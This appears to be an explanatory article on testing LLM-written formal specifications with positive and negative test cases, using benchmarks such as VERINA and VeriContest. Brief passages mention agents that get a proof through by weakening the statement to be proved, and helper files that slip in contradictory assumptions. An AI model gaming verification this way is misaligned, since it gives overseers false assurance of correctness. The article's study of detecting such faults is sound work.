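# Checking LLM-generated code and formal specifications with positive and negative tests

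## Contracts, proofs and tests

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires, with a machine checking the proof. The proof covers every input, whereas a test compares the program's output on one input with a known right answer, so passing a test suite is evidence only about the inputs it contains. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, so engineers mostly reserved the method for software such as compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code.

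Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, have reduced the effort of verifying programs. A model can now write a program, a specification for it and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker will catch a mistake in the proof but not a specification that describes the wrong behavior, because what the user wanted exists only in the user's head or in a few sentences of English that aren't part of the proof. Researchers therefore test specifications on concrete cases, some correct and some deliberately wrong, to see whether the specification accepts the correct ones and rejects the others.

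### The claim a verifier proves

A specification, or contract, has two parts. The precondition, P, is a formula about the input, true of exactly those inputs the program must handle. The postcondition, Q, is a formula about an input and an output together, true when the output is acceptable for that input. The verifier is the tool that checks the proof, and what it establishes about a program is this:

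For every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, program(x)) is true.

When P is false, the program can do anything, including crash or return a meaningless result, and the claim is still true.

Take the job of removing the element at index k from an array of integers. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, used this task to introduce their benchmark, a set of 189 programming problems in the language Lean, each with an English description, a program, a specification and test cases. The input is an array s and a natural number k, and positions count from zero. The precondition is k < size(s). In an array of five elements the valid indices are therefore 0 to 4, and an empty array has no valid index, so the program never has to deal with one. The postcondition joins three clauses with "and":

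- Length: size(result) = size(s) − 1.
- Before k: for every i < k, result[i] = s[i].
- From k on: for every i with k ≤ i < size(result), result[i] = s[i + 1].

Together, the clauses fix the length of the output and the value at every position, so each valid input has exactly one acceptable output. Many contracts are looser for good reason. For example, if the task is to find any position where a given number occurs, there may be several correct answers, and a good postcondition accepts them all.

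The contract doesn't specify how the program computes its answer. VERINA's own program is a single call to a library routine that erases an element, but a loop that copies the array and skips position k would meet the same contract. Ye and colleagues wrote the benchmark's specifications so that none could also serve as the program; otherwise, a model given the specification could have copied it as its code.

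In Lean, the claim becomes a theorem that, for any s and k, given a proof that k < size(s), the three clauses hold of s, k and the function's result. The function takes the proof of the precondition as an argument. To call it on a five-element array with k = 5, a programmer would have to supply a proof that 5 < 5, which doesn't exist.

### Solvers and written-out proofs

Verifiers differ in how much of the proving they automate. Dafny is a programming language with built-in contracts, and Verus adds contracts to Rust, a systems programming language. Both leave most of the proving to an SMT solver, a program that automatically tries to prove or disprove logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), Dafny translates the code and its contract into an intermediate language called Boogie, turns the result into formulas, and has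 a solver called Z3 try to prove them.

The programmer, or the model, still has to supply hints, usually loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. For a loop that builds the shortened array one element at a time, the invariant could be that after i steps the output has i elements and all of them are correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Dafny must then prove that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop has stopped. In this example, the loop stops at i = size(s) − 1, when the output has its full length and every element is correct. Assertions are smaller hints, facts that Dafny must prove at one point in the code and can use afterwards. Once the proof succeeds, Dafny can compile the program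 into an ordinary language such as Python, Java or C++ (*AxDafny*, 2026), so the verified program can run alongside unverified software.

A failed Dafny verification is hard to interpret. The program may be wrong, or the program and contract may both be correct but the invariant too weak for the solver to complete the proof. Ye and colleagues write that solvers behave as black boxes, which makes such proofs brittle and hard to debug.

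Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The user or the model writes the proof, with automation filling in some of the steps, and a small component called the kernel checks it. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that the kernel is the only part of Lean users have to trust. Because the steps are explicit, a model can also see where a proof fails and work from there.

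The contents of a proof still need checking. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing argument, and Ye and colleagues count any proof containing it as a failure. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) presents a system that translates Python into either Dafny or Lean, and reports an audit that found a subtler problem. A helper file for the Lean version could add a contradiction as an assumption, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Tools can screen for tricks of this kind, but even a proof without them, in Dafny or Lean, is only about the P and Q that somebody wrote.

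### Positive and negative tests

A positive test is a valid input paired with a correct output, and a right specification accepts both. A negative test is either an invalid input or a valid input paired with a wrong output, and a right specification rejects it. Ye and colleagues give five for the array task, all on the array [1,2,3,4,5]:

| k | Output | Kind of test | Part of the specification that rejects it |
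|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [1,2,4,5] | Positive | None |
| 5 | None given | Negative | Precondition |
| 2 | [1,2,4] | Negative | Length clause |
| 2 | [2,2,4,5] | Negative | Clause for elements before k |
| 2 | [1,2,4,4] | Negative | Clause for elements from k on |

The output [1,2,4,4] has the right length and begins correctly, but its last element should be 5, the value at position 4 of the original array. Each wrong output breaks one clause and satisfies the other two, so it can be used to detect when that clause is missing. For example, if a model left out the clause for elements from k on, its postcondition would accept [1,2,4,4], and the verdicts on the other four cases would not change.

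A negative test pairs an input with a wrong output. It can check a contract but not a program, because a program takes only the input and produces its own output, while a postcondition takes both and evaluates to true or false. A positive test can check the program, by running it and comparing the outputs, and the contract, by evaluating it on the pair. VERINA follows this division, scoring generated code with positive tests alone and generated specifications with both kinds. The median problem in the benchmark has 5 positive tests and 12 negative ones.

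### Cheap proofs, unreviewed specifications

For most of the field's history, writing the proof took the most work. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed proofs eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Early language models did not help much. When VERINA came out in 2025, the best model Ye and colleagues tried wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems but proved only 3.6% in one attempt.

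In December of that year, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would nevertheless bring formal verification into the mainstream. He reasoned that a model's fabrications do unusually little harm in proof writing, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, which wastes only time. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it was hard to deny this had happened, but added that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

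*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 22, 2026) describes the project that best shows the new scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the verification company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test runs a library on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines. They are written in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, has a kernel to check them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

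EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points into the libraries and any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to a model of the machine in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed memory budget. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

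This contract's precondition covers more inputs than any test suite could exhaust, but its postcondition mostly amounts to "nothing goes badly wrong". The postcondition came from existing fuzz tests, so nobody had to work out afresh what each library is for. An array-removal function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy such a postcondition, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the output. To prove that the function removes the right element, somebody has to write the three clauses. Sometimes a public document specifies what they should contain. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. Most functions have no published standard, and increasingly the model that writes the function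 also writes its contract.

In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) locate the new bottleneck in two questions that a checker leaves open: whether the formal model represents the real program, and whether the specification expresses what people want. The first question is serious when an LLM translates code into another language for the prover, because the proof is then about the translation. Working on the compiled code, as Anthropic did, avoids that risk, though the descriptions of the processor and of Linux still have to be right. The second question remains even with a perfect translation, and Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for getting a proof through can do so by weakening the statement to be proved.

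A model can also produce an empty result without bad incentives. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method for generating code by way of Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 small Python problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The model was following its instructions, since the worked example in the prompt had no postcondition and put the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Dafny still proved some properties, such as termination, but "99.1% verified" did not mean that 99.1% of the programs had been proved to compute the right answers.

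If one model writes a program and then describes that program in logic, the proof is trivial and the contract adds nothing. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues kept the model from seeing its code while it wrote the specification. That precaution fails if the model misreads the request in the same way twice. Suppose it takes "index" to count from one. It writes the precondition 1 ≤ k ≤ size(s), a matching postcondition, and a program that deletes the second element when k = 2. The program satisfies this contract, so the proof succeeds. The cases in the table expose the error. On [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2, the program returns [1,3,4,5] and the postcondition rejects the correct answer, [1,2,4,5]. The precondition also accepts k = 5, which is out of range.

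## Four ways a specification can be wrong, and which of them a proof checker misses

The precondition 1 ≤ k ≤ size(s) accepts the out-of-range index k = 5 and rejects the valid index k = 0. Accepting invalid inputs usually makes the proof of a correct program fail, because the program must then give a good answer for inputs that may not have one. If a precondition instead rejects valid inputs, the proof succeeds with no sign that those inputs were left out.

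Postconditions can go wrong in the same two ways, which makes four possible errors. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition the user intended, and P̂ and Q̂ the ones the model wrote.

### The four errors as formulas

A precondition picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition picks out a set of outputs for each input. The model's contract is right if its sets are the intended ones. Two sets are the same when each lies inside the other, and in logic "A lies inside B" is the implication "if something is in A, then it is in B". Each error is the failure of one such implication:

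- Precondition too strong: P(x) ⇒ P̂(x) fails for some input x.
- Precondition too weak: P̂(x) ⇒ P(x) fails for some input x.
- Postcondition too strong: P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y) fails for some input x and output y.
- Postcondition too weak: P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) fails for some input x and output y.

The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so one input, or one input-output pair, is enough to show the error. Ye and colleagues use these four implications to score the specifications that models write for VERINA.

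In the array task, a model might make an off-by-one error and write k < size(s) − 1. On [1,2,3,4,5], this condition is too strong because it rejects the valid index 4. The five test cases in the earlier table would not catch the error, because every valid input there has k = 2. The suite needs another positive test with k = 4 and the output [1,2,3,4]. The opposite error, k < size(s) + 1, is too weak, and the invalid input k = 5 catches it.

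A postcondition without its third clause, the one for elements from k on, is too weak. With k = 2 it accepts any four-element array that begins with 1 and 2, including [1,2,4,4] and [1,2,900,−7]. Now suppose the model takes "remove the element" to mean removing every occurrence of its value, and adds a fourth clause requiring that s[k] not occur in the result. This postcondition is too strong. It still accepts the correct output for [1,2,3,4,5], where no number repeats. But for [1,3,3] with k = 1, it rejects the correct output, [1,3], because that still contains a 3. The table had no array with a repeated value, so this case must also be added to the suite.

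*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four errors with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, where the answer is −1 if the number is absent. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before is too strong, since it rejects [10,20,20,20,30]. One that checks only the array's length is too weak, since it accepts the unsorted [3,2,3]. A postcondition that requires the answer to be a position holding the number is too strong, because it rejects −1 when the number is absent. One that allows any position holding the number, not just the leftmost, is too weak, because it accepts position 3 for the number 20 in [10,20,20,20,30], although the leftmost 20 is at position 1.

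The P(x) in the two postcondition formulas limits the comparison to valid inputs. Suppose the model's postcondition reads "if k < size(s), then the three clauses hold". For k = 5 it accepts any output and so differs from Q, but the difference does not matter because k = 5 is invalid. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) omit P(x) in *VerusEval*, a framework for judging contracts that models write for Verus, so that each failed implication points to only one condition, the precondition or the postcondition. They accept that some of the differences they find may lie entirely in inputs that neither contract covers.

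### What the verifier does with correct code

Suppose a program satisfies the intended contract, but the verifier checks it against the model's contract instead. The verifier must then prove that for every x, if P̂(x) is true, then Q̂(x, program(x)) is true. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes how Dafny does this. Dafny's intermediate language uses the code and the postcondition to compute the weakest precondition, which is the condition on the input that is necessary and sufficient for the code to finish with the postcondition true. The solver then has to prove that the stated precondition implies the weakest precondition.

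An implication becomes easier to prove when its left side covers fewer cases or its right side covers more. A too-strong precondition narrows the left side. A too-weak postcondition widens the right side, because more inputs lead to an output that satisfies it. A correct program that meets the intended contract therefore also meets the model's contract, and the proof checker detects neither error. Some incorrect programs pass too. With the precondition k < size(s) − 1, a program that crashes whenever it has to remove the last element passes. If the postcondition lacks its third clause, a program that copies the first k elements and fills the remaining positions with zeros also passes.

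*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write Dafny specifications, treats the whole contract as one formula, P̂ ⇒ Q̂, which accepts an input-output pair if the input is outside P̂ or the output satisfies Q̂. Strengthening the precondition P̂ or weakening the postcondition Q̂ makes the formula accept more pairs, so either change weakens the contract as a whole. For example, with the precondition k < size(s) − 1, the formula accepts every output for k = 4, even [99].

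A single specification can contain both of the errors that a proof checker misses. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a language model wrote for a Java method. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition allows only the characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order, so it excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so it would allow the method to turn "a" into "Q". OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted the specification. Fixing it requires a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition, but a "verified" result doesn't show that either change is needed.

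A silent error may show up later, when other verified code calls the function. Huang and colleagues point out that a verifier checks a caller against the contract of the function it calls, not that function's code. A caller that removes the last of five elements would have to prove 4 < 4, so its proof would fail. If the third clause is missing, a caller can't prove anything about the elements after position k. But the failure then appears in the caller, not in the specification that contains the mistake, and unverified callers produce no failure.

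A too-weak precondition makes the verifier's task harder. With k < size(s) + 1, the program must also satisfy the three clauses on [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 5. The length clause requires four elements. The clause for elements before k requires result[4] to equal s[4], which is 5, but a four-element array has nothing at position 4. (In VERINA's Lean notation, reading past the end of an integer array yields 0, which isn't 5 either.) No output satisfies both clauses, so the proof fails for every program. The too-strong postcondition also makes every proof fail, because on [1,3,3] with k = 1 the three original clauses require the output [1,3] and the added clause forbids a 3.

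While preparing an experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how often such errors make a proof fail. They started from 395 verified programs whose contracts they had proved equivalent to a reference specification, and changed the precondition or the postcondition without changing the code or the proof hints. Verification failed in 729 of 845 attempts to weaken a precondition and in 691 of 948 attempts to strengthen a postcondition. Some of those failures may have occurred because the proof hints no longer sufficed, rather than because the code broke the new contract. A fair number of the changed contracts still passed verification.

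A specification that demands too much can still pass a proof checker because code often does more than its user asked. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, had models add contracts to 110 Dafny programs. One program searches an array from left to right and should return any index where a given value occurs, or −1. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that also allowed results below −1, a correct one, and one that demanded the first occurrence. Dafny verified the same code against all three. The last is too strong, but the code satisfies it because a left-to-right search always finds the first occurrence. When Faria and colleagues compared the final contracts with those of experts, they found four that weren't equivalent, all of which the code satisfied. One had a too-strong postcondition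 and three had too-weak preconditions, one of which didn't exclude empty arrays, though the program handles them safely.

If a contract has only faults of this kind, any program proved against it is correct. Suppose P̂ accepts every valid input, Q̂ rejects every wrong output for a valid input, and the proof succeeds. For any valid input x, P̂(x) is true, so the proof gives Q̂(x, program(x)). Since Q̂ rejects every wrong output for x, Q(x, program(x)) is also true. However, the contract can reject correct programs, as the linear search contract would reject one that returns the last occurrence, and callers could come to depend on a guarantee nobody intended.

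So a wrong program passes the verifier only if the precondition is too strong or the postcondition too weak in some case. A model that misreads the task tends to write conditions that are too strong in some cases and too weak in others. For example, with k = 2, the postcondition from the model that counts from one rejects the correct output [1,2,4,5], so it is too strong, and accepts the incorrect [1,3,4,5], so it is also too weak. Either a positive or a negative test would be enough to find the mistake.

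| Error | Array example | Verifier, given correct code | Test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | k < size(s) − 1 | Proof succeeds | Positive: [1,2,3,4,5], k = 4, output [1,2,3,4] |
| Precondition too weak | k < size(s) + 1 | Proof usually fails | Negative, invalid input: [1,2,3,4,5], k = 5 |
| Postcondition too strong | Added clause: s[k] does not occur in the result | Proof usually fails | Positive: [1,3,3], k = 1, output [1,3] |
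| Postcondition too weak | No clause for elements from k on | Proof succeeds | Negative, wrong output: [1,2,3,4,5], k = 2, output [1,2,4,4] |

The row for too-strong postconditions needs a qualification when a task has several correct answers. If the proof has succeeded, the program's own outputs satisfy the postcondition, so positive tests made by running that program can never expose the error. Wang and colleagues had this problem with 72 contracts whose strengthened postconditions Verus still accepted. Their test suites took correct outputs from a reference program and detected none of the 72. To expose the error in the linear search, a test needs a correct answer that the program would not have given, such as position 3 for the value 3 in [3,2,1,3]. This problem can't arise in the array-removal task, because each valid input has only one correct output.

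### Vacuous proofs

The most extreme silent errors leave a proof that proves nothing about the program. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program passes. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) shows a Dafny method with a self-contradictory precondition, from which Dafny proves the postcondition 2 == 3. Every program also passes if the postcondition is always true, whether the model writes "ensures true" or omits the postcondition.

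Researchers call such proofs vacuous. The word comes from model checking, a branch of verification that checks formulas about how a system behaves over time. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that a formula of the form "if A happens, then B" can pass simply because A never happens. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea in 2003 to any formula with a part that doesn't affect the result, and commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity.

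A verifier can do some of this checking itself. Wang and colleagues have Verus try to prove that a model's precondition is equivalent to "false", or its postcondition to "true". If either proof succeeds, the contract is vacuous. An older technique, smoke testing, inserts the statement "assert false" at points in the program. If the verifier can prove it, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or the program can never reach it.

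ProofPulse instead identifies which lines of the source the proof used. When the solver finishes a proof, it can report a set of facts that were sufficient, and the tool traces those facts back to the source. In the 2 == 3 example, the precondition alone is sufficient and the proof uses nothing from the method body, so the tool marks the body red. This works well for contradictions but less well for postconditions that are only somewhat too weak. Silva and colleagues tried it on 252 Dafny programs that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had written and people had graded. On its most precise setting, the tool never flagged a postcondition that the graders thought strong, but it caught only 13 of the 34 that they thought inadequate. In the other 21, the proof used every line of code even though the postcondition left out part of what the program should do.

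Searching the contract's text has a similar limit. Vempaty and colleagues describe a Dafny program for finding the largest number in a list. The specification defines a good formula, MaxCorrect, but the program's contract never refers to it, so the verifier has no functional postcondition to prove. A simple text search finds that omission. In their next example, the contract does refer to MaxCorrect, but the formula accepts any non-negative number. The program returns 0 on [5,3,7], yet Dafny verifies it and the search finds no problem.

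A precondition that no input satisfies rejects every positive test, and a postcondition that is always true accepts every wrong output, so one positive test and one wrong output are enough to detect both errors. Subtler errors require more carefully chosen cases.

A postcondition can also be uninformative because it merely repeats the code. For VERINA's array program, such a postcondition would require the result to equal what the library's erase routine returns for s and k. This allows only one output, so it isn't vacuous, but the proof is trivial, and the postcondition is correct only if the program is. If the program wrongly deletes the element after position k, then for s = [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2 the copied postcondition accepts [1,2,3,5] and rejects the correct [1,2,4,5], and the proof still succeeds. Ye and colleagues leave an automatic check for such copies to future work.

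Milder versions are harder to object to. For a program that counts the distinct values in a sorted array, the expert contract that Faria and colleagues use defines the result as the size of the set of the array's elements. Claude Opus 4.5 instead wrote a recursive function that goes through the array and adds one whenever an element differs from its neighbor. The two are equivalent for sorted arrays, so a proof against Claude's version also shows that the program meets the expert contract. But a reader has to work through an algorithm to check that Claude's contract is right, and a contract is supposed to make that unnecessary.

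Whether a contract like these counts as wrong depends on what it is compared with. Huang and colleagues compare it with the program, and say their measure isn't meant to infer intentions that are missing from the code. A contract that exactly matches a buggy program therefore scores perfectly. In their example, a Dafny method returns the maximum of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A model's contract excludes empty arrays and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so it would allow 100 as the maximum of [3,1,4,1,5]. They count the precondition as too strong because the program has a defined answer for the empty array, but the same precondition would be right if the user had never wanted to allow empty arrays. Faria and colleagues compare contracts with the English description instead, and by that standard a contract that allowed the empty array was wrong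 even though the code could handle it.

### From implications to test verdicts

Each of the four implications is a claim about every input, and proving it can be as hard as verifying a program. Ye and colleagues judged the available provers too unreliable for this, so they checked the implications only on VERINA's test cases, which is much simpler.

It depends on the reference specification, P and Q, classifying every test correctly, which Ye and colleagues ensured when they built the suite. P and Q are both true on a positive test. P is false on an invalid input. On a wrong-output test, P is true because the input is valid, and Q is false. These values can replace P and Q in each implication.

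The implication P(x) ⇒ P̂(x) fails when a precondition is too strong. It is true on every invalid input because P(x) is false there, so tests only need to check that P̂ accepts the valid inputs. The converse, P̂(x) ⇒ P(x), is true on every valid input because P(x) is true there, so tests only need to check that P̂ rejects the invalid inputs.

The postcondition formulas reduce in the same way. In P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y), the left side is true only on positive tests, so Q̂ must accept those. The formula P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) always holds on positive tests, because the right side is true, and on invalid inputs, because the left side is false. It therefore only requires Q̂ to reject the wrong-output tests.

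| Kind of test | P ⇒ P̂ | P̂ ⇒ P | P ∧ Q ⇒ Q̂ | P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | P̂ must accept | Always true | Q̂ must accept | Always true |
| Negative, invalid input | Always true | P̂ must reject | Always true | Always true |
| Negative, wrong output | P̂ must accept | Always true | Always true | Q̂ must reject |

Ye and colleagues write in their derivation that P is false on all negative tests. That is true only of tests with invalid inputs, since a wrong-output test such as k = 2 with [1,2,4,4] has a valid input. The error doesn't affect their scores, because VERINA records whether each negative test violates the precondition or the postcondition.

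The evaluator no longer has to compute P and Q. It needs only the label on each test, which doesn't have to come from a formal specification. If a person or a trusted program can label [1,2,4,5] as right for k = 2 and [1,2,4,4] as wrong, nobody has to write the three clauses in logic to find out whether a model got them right. Agarwal and colleagues rely on this in Verus-SpecGym, where the cases come from the programming-contest site Codeforces and there are no expert-written specifications.

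The drawback is that the reduced check covers only the suite. A failed test is a counterexample, so it refutes the full implication. A passed suite shows only that none of its cases is a counterexample. This can be weak evidence, since k < size(s) − 1 passes all five of the original array cases.

Proof remains an option where the formulas are simple. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems for Verus, uses a language model to write proofs of both precondition implications, Verus to check them, and tests for the postconditions. Wang and colleagues try to prove all four implications. A successful proof covers every input, which no test suite can do. But a failed attempt may mean only that the solver stopped without an answer, and it doesn't provide an input on which the contracts disagree.

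### What "sound" and "complete" mean in different papers

Most of this research uses "sound" and "complete" instead of "too strong" and "too weak", but which word goes with which error varies from paper to paper.

Ye and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparing sets of programs. A specification is sound if every program that meets it is correct by the intended specification, and complete if every correct program meets it. A precondition that is too strong is unsound because wrong programs can then meet the specification, such as the one that crashes on the last element. A sound precondition therefore accepts all valid inputs, which can seem backwards at first. Wang and colleagues use the terms the same way. In this usage, the errors a proof checker misses are failures of soundness, and the ones that usually make a proof fail are failures of completeness.

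Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition sound if every input it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid input. VERINA uses the two terms the other way around. The papers agree that a sound postcondition rejects wrong outputs. They differ on preconditions because they treat excluded inputs differently. Agarwal and colleagues compare sets of input-output pairs, so excluding k = 4 from a contract shrinks the set by removing every pair with k = 4. VERINA considers the set of programs that meet the contract, which grows when k = 4 is excluded.

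Xie and colleagues also define the terms by reference to programs, but they reverse VERINA's meanings. A specification is sound if all code that solves the problem satisfies it, and complete if all code that satisfies it solves the problem. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, use the terms the same way as Xie and colleagues. Their contract is sound if each violation points to a real bug, and complete if every buggy program violates it. Huang and colleagues do too, except that they replace the intended behavior with the given program, so a "sound" specification is one that Dafny can verify. Misu and colleagues use "correct" instead of "sound" for a condition that accepts what it should, and "complete" for one that rejects what it should.

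| Property of the condition | Error if it is missing | Ye and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Misu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition accepts every valid input | Too strong | Sound | Complete | Complete | Correct |
| Precondition rejects every invalid input | Too weak | Complete | Sound | Sound | Complete |
| Postcondition accepts every correct output | Too strong | Complete | Complete | Sound | Correct |
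| Postcondition rejects every wrong output | Too weak | Sound | Sound | Complete | Complete |

One VeriContest problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, with −1 for both if it is absent. An early version of the postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues call that postcondition incomplete, but it is unsound by the definitions in VERINA and Verus-SpecGym. A reader using those definitions would misread "incomplete" as meaning that the postcondition rejects a correct answer.

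## Where the valid and invalid test cases come from

To test a contract, researchers need concrete cases labeled in advance by whether a correct contract would accept or reject them. Labeling the cases is harder than making up inputs, because the labels have to come from something other than the contract under test. Testers call that source the oracle. It can be a trusted program, the automatic judge of a programming contest, or a person who knows what the function is for.

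The array task needs only a simple oracle because each valid input has one correct output. Once somebody has confirmed that [1,2,4,5] is right for [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, every other array is wrong. A benchmark with hundreds of problems can't rely on such a simple oracle, because some problems have many correct answers and others have complicated rules about which inputs are valid. Researchers have obtained test cases by changing correct ones by hand, generating them with programs, collecting attacks from programming contests, and asking a language model to write them from an English requirement.

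### Changing correct cases by hand

For VERINA, Ye and colleagues started with the tests that came with each problem. They took 49 problems from a Dafny version of MBPP (a collection of short Python exercises), 59 from CloverBench (another Dafny collection), and 81 from student submissions for a course on theorem proving. They then added positive tests, some by hand and some with a language model, until the tests for each problem ran every line of its reference program, which is called full line coverage.

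Lean has no robust tool for measuring test coverage, so Ye and colleagues measured it on Python versions of the programs. Where there was no Python version, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote one from the problem description and a person checked it. The Lean program may be organized differently from the Python one, so Ye and colleagues also checked by hand that each problem's tests cover the Lean code.

A few tests can be enough for full line coverage of a short program. VERINA's array program is a single library call, so one test with k = 2 covers all of it. The test with k = 4 exposes the too-strong precondition k < size(s) − 1, but adding it doesn't increase coverage.

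Ye and colleagues made negative tests by changing each positive test in at least three ways, so that it broke either the precondition or the postcondition. For functions that return true or false, they made one negative test instead of three, because each input has only one wrong answer. The published dataset on Hugging Face includes a function that triples an integer. For the input 0, the correct output is 0 and the wrong outputs are 1, −1 and 10.

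No problem in VERINA has more than 27 negative tests, which is few enough for people to read, and at least two of the researchers reviewed every problem. This manual work limits how far the method can scale, and Ye and colleagues expect that a much larger benchmark would need a language model to do part of the annotation.

### Generating cases with programs

VeriContest has five times as many problems as VERINA and, for a typical problem, about two hundred times as many negative tests. Its problems come from Codeforces and LeetCode. Neither site publishes its hidden tests, so Xie and colleagues used programs to generate the test cases.

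A language model first writes a generator, a small program that builds valid inputs from random numbers. It also writes a proof that every input the generator can produce satisfies the expert-reviewed precondition, and Verus checks this proof. For the array task, a generator could take a non-empty array s and any natural number n, and set k to the remainder after dividing n by size(s). The remainder is always smaller than size(s), so Verus could prove k < size(s) for every s and n.

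Many generators have several modes. One mode might insert, remove or swap elements while keeping an array sorted. Other modes target likely mistakes by producing the smallest and largest inputs, values at the limits of their range, or arrays full of duplicates. Xie and colleagues run the reference program on the inputs and record its outputs as the correct ones. The average problem has 246.4 positive tests, which together run 99.6% of the lines of the verified code.

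The proof ensures that the positive tests contain no invalid inputs, unless the expert-reviewed precondition is too weak. The random and adversarial modes matter because the proof doesn't ensure variety. A generator that always returned k = 0 would pass the same check.

Xie and colleagues then try to make ten wrong outputs for every correct one, in three stages:

1. **Flawed programs from a language model.** The model reads the problem and the correct program and writes five mutants, copies that each contain a different kind of mistake, such as an off-by-one error, swapped indices or a missing edge case. Xie and colleagues keep a mutant only if it passes some of the positive tests and fails others. They save its output wherever it differs from the reference program's.
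2. **Mechanical changes to the code.** A tool called cargo-mutants makes small edits to the correct program, such as swapping an operator, negating a condition or replacing a return value. Together, the first two stages can supply up to eight wrong outputs for each correct one.
3. **Direct changes to the output.** These fill the remaining gap without running any program. For an array of integers, the changes include adding 1 to an element or subtracting 1 from it, swapping two elements, reversing or sorting the array, adding an element at either end, and replacing an element with 0.

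Direct changes take the least work, but they can miss an error that a flawed program would expose. Suppose a model's postcondition requires only that the result be s with any one element removed, rather than the element at position k. For [10,20,30,40,50] with k = 2, the correct output is [10,20,40,50]. None of the direct changes to this output produces another array that is s with one element removed, so the postcondition rejects all the wrong outputs and its error goes unnoticed. A mutant that removes the element after position k returns [10,20,30,50], which the postcondition wrongly accepts. This mutant could also survive the filter in the first stage, because it gives the right answer whenever the elements at k and k + 1 are equal.

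The median problem has 268.5 positive tests and 2,610 negative ones. The ratio of negative to positive tests is slightly under ten because some problems have yes-or-no answers, which leave only one or a few wrong outputs for each input.

Security courses are another source of realistic flawed programs. Stanford's *VeriBench*, a benchmark for translating Python into verified Lean, includes 227 pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one safe, based on lectures from an MIT course. In one pair, both functions copy bytes into a buffer, but only the safe one first checks that they fit. VeriBench uses the pairs to judge whether a model's theorems include the safety condition. The vulnerable functions could also be used as ready-made mutants for testing a contract.

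### Collecting attacks from programming contests

Agarwal and colleagues took most of their wrong outputs for Verus-SpecGym from programs whose authors had believed they were correct. On Codeforces, after a competitor's program has passed the official tests, another competitor can try to break it by submitting an input on which it might fail. The site calls this a hack. Codeforces has one program, the validator, that decides whether the input obeys the rules of the problem, and another, the checker, that decides whether the attacked program's output is correct. Agarwal and colleagues use these two verdicts to sort the hacks into four groups:

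| Codeforces' verdict | What goes into the suite | What a right contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Input invalid | The input | Precondition rejects it |
| Input valid | The input | Precondition accepts it |
| Input valid, output wrong | The input and output | Postcondition rejects them |
| Input valid, output correct | The input and output | Postcondition accepts them |

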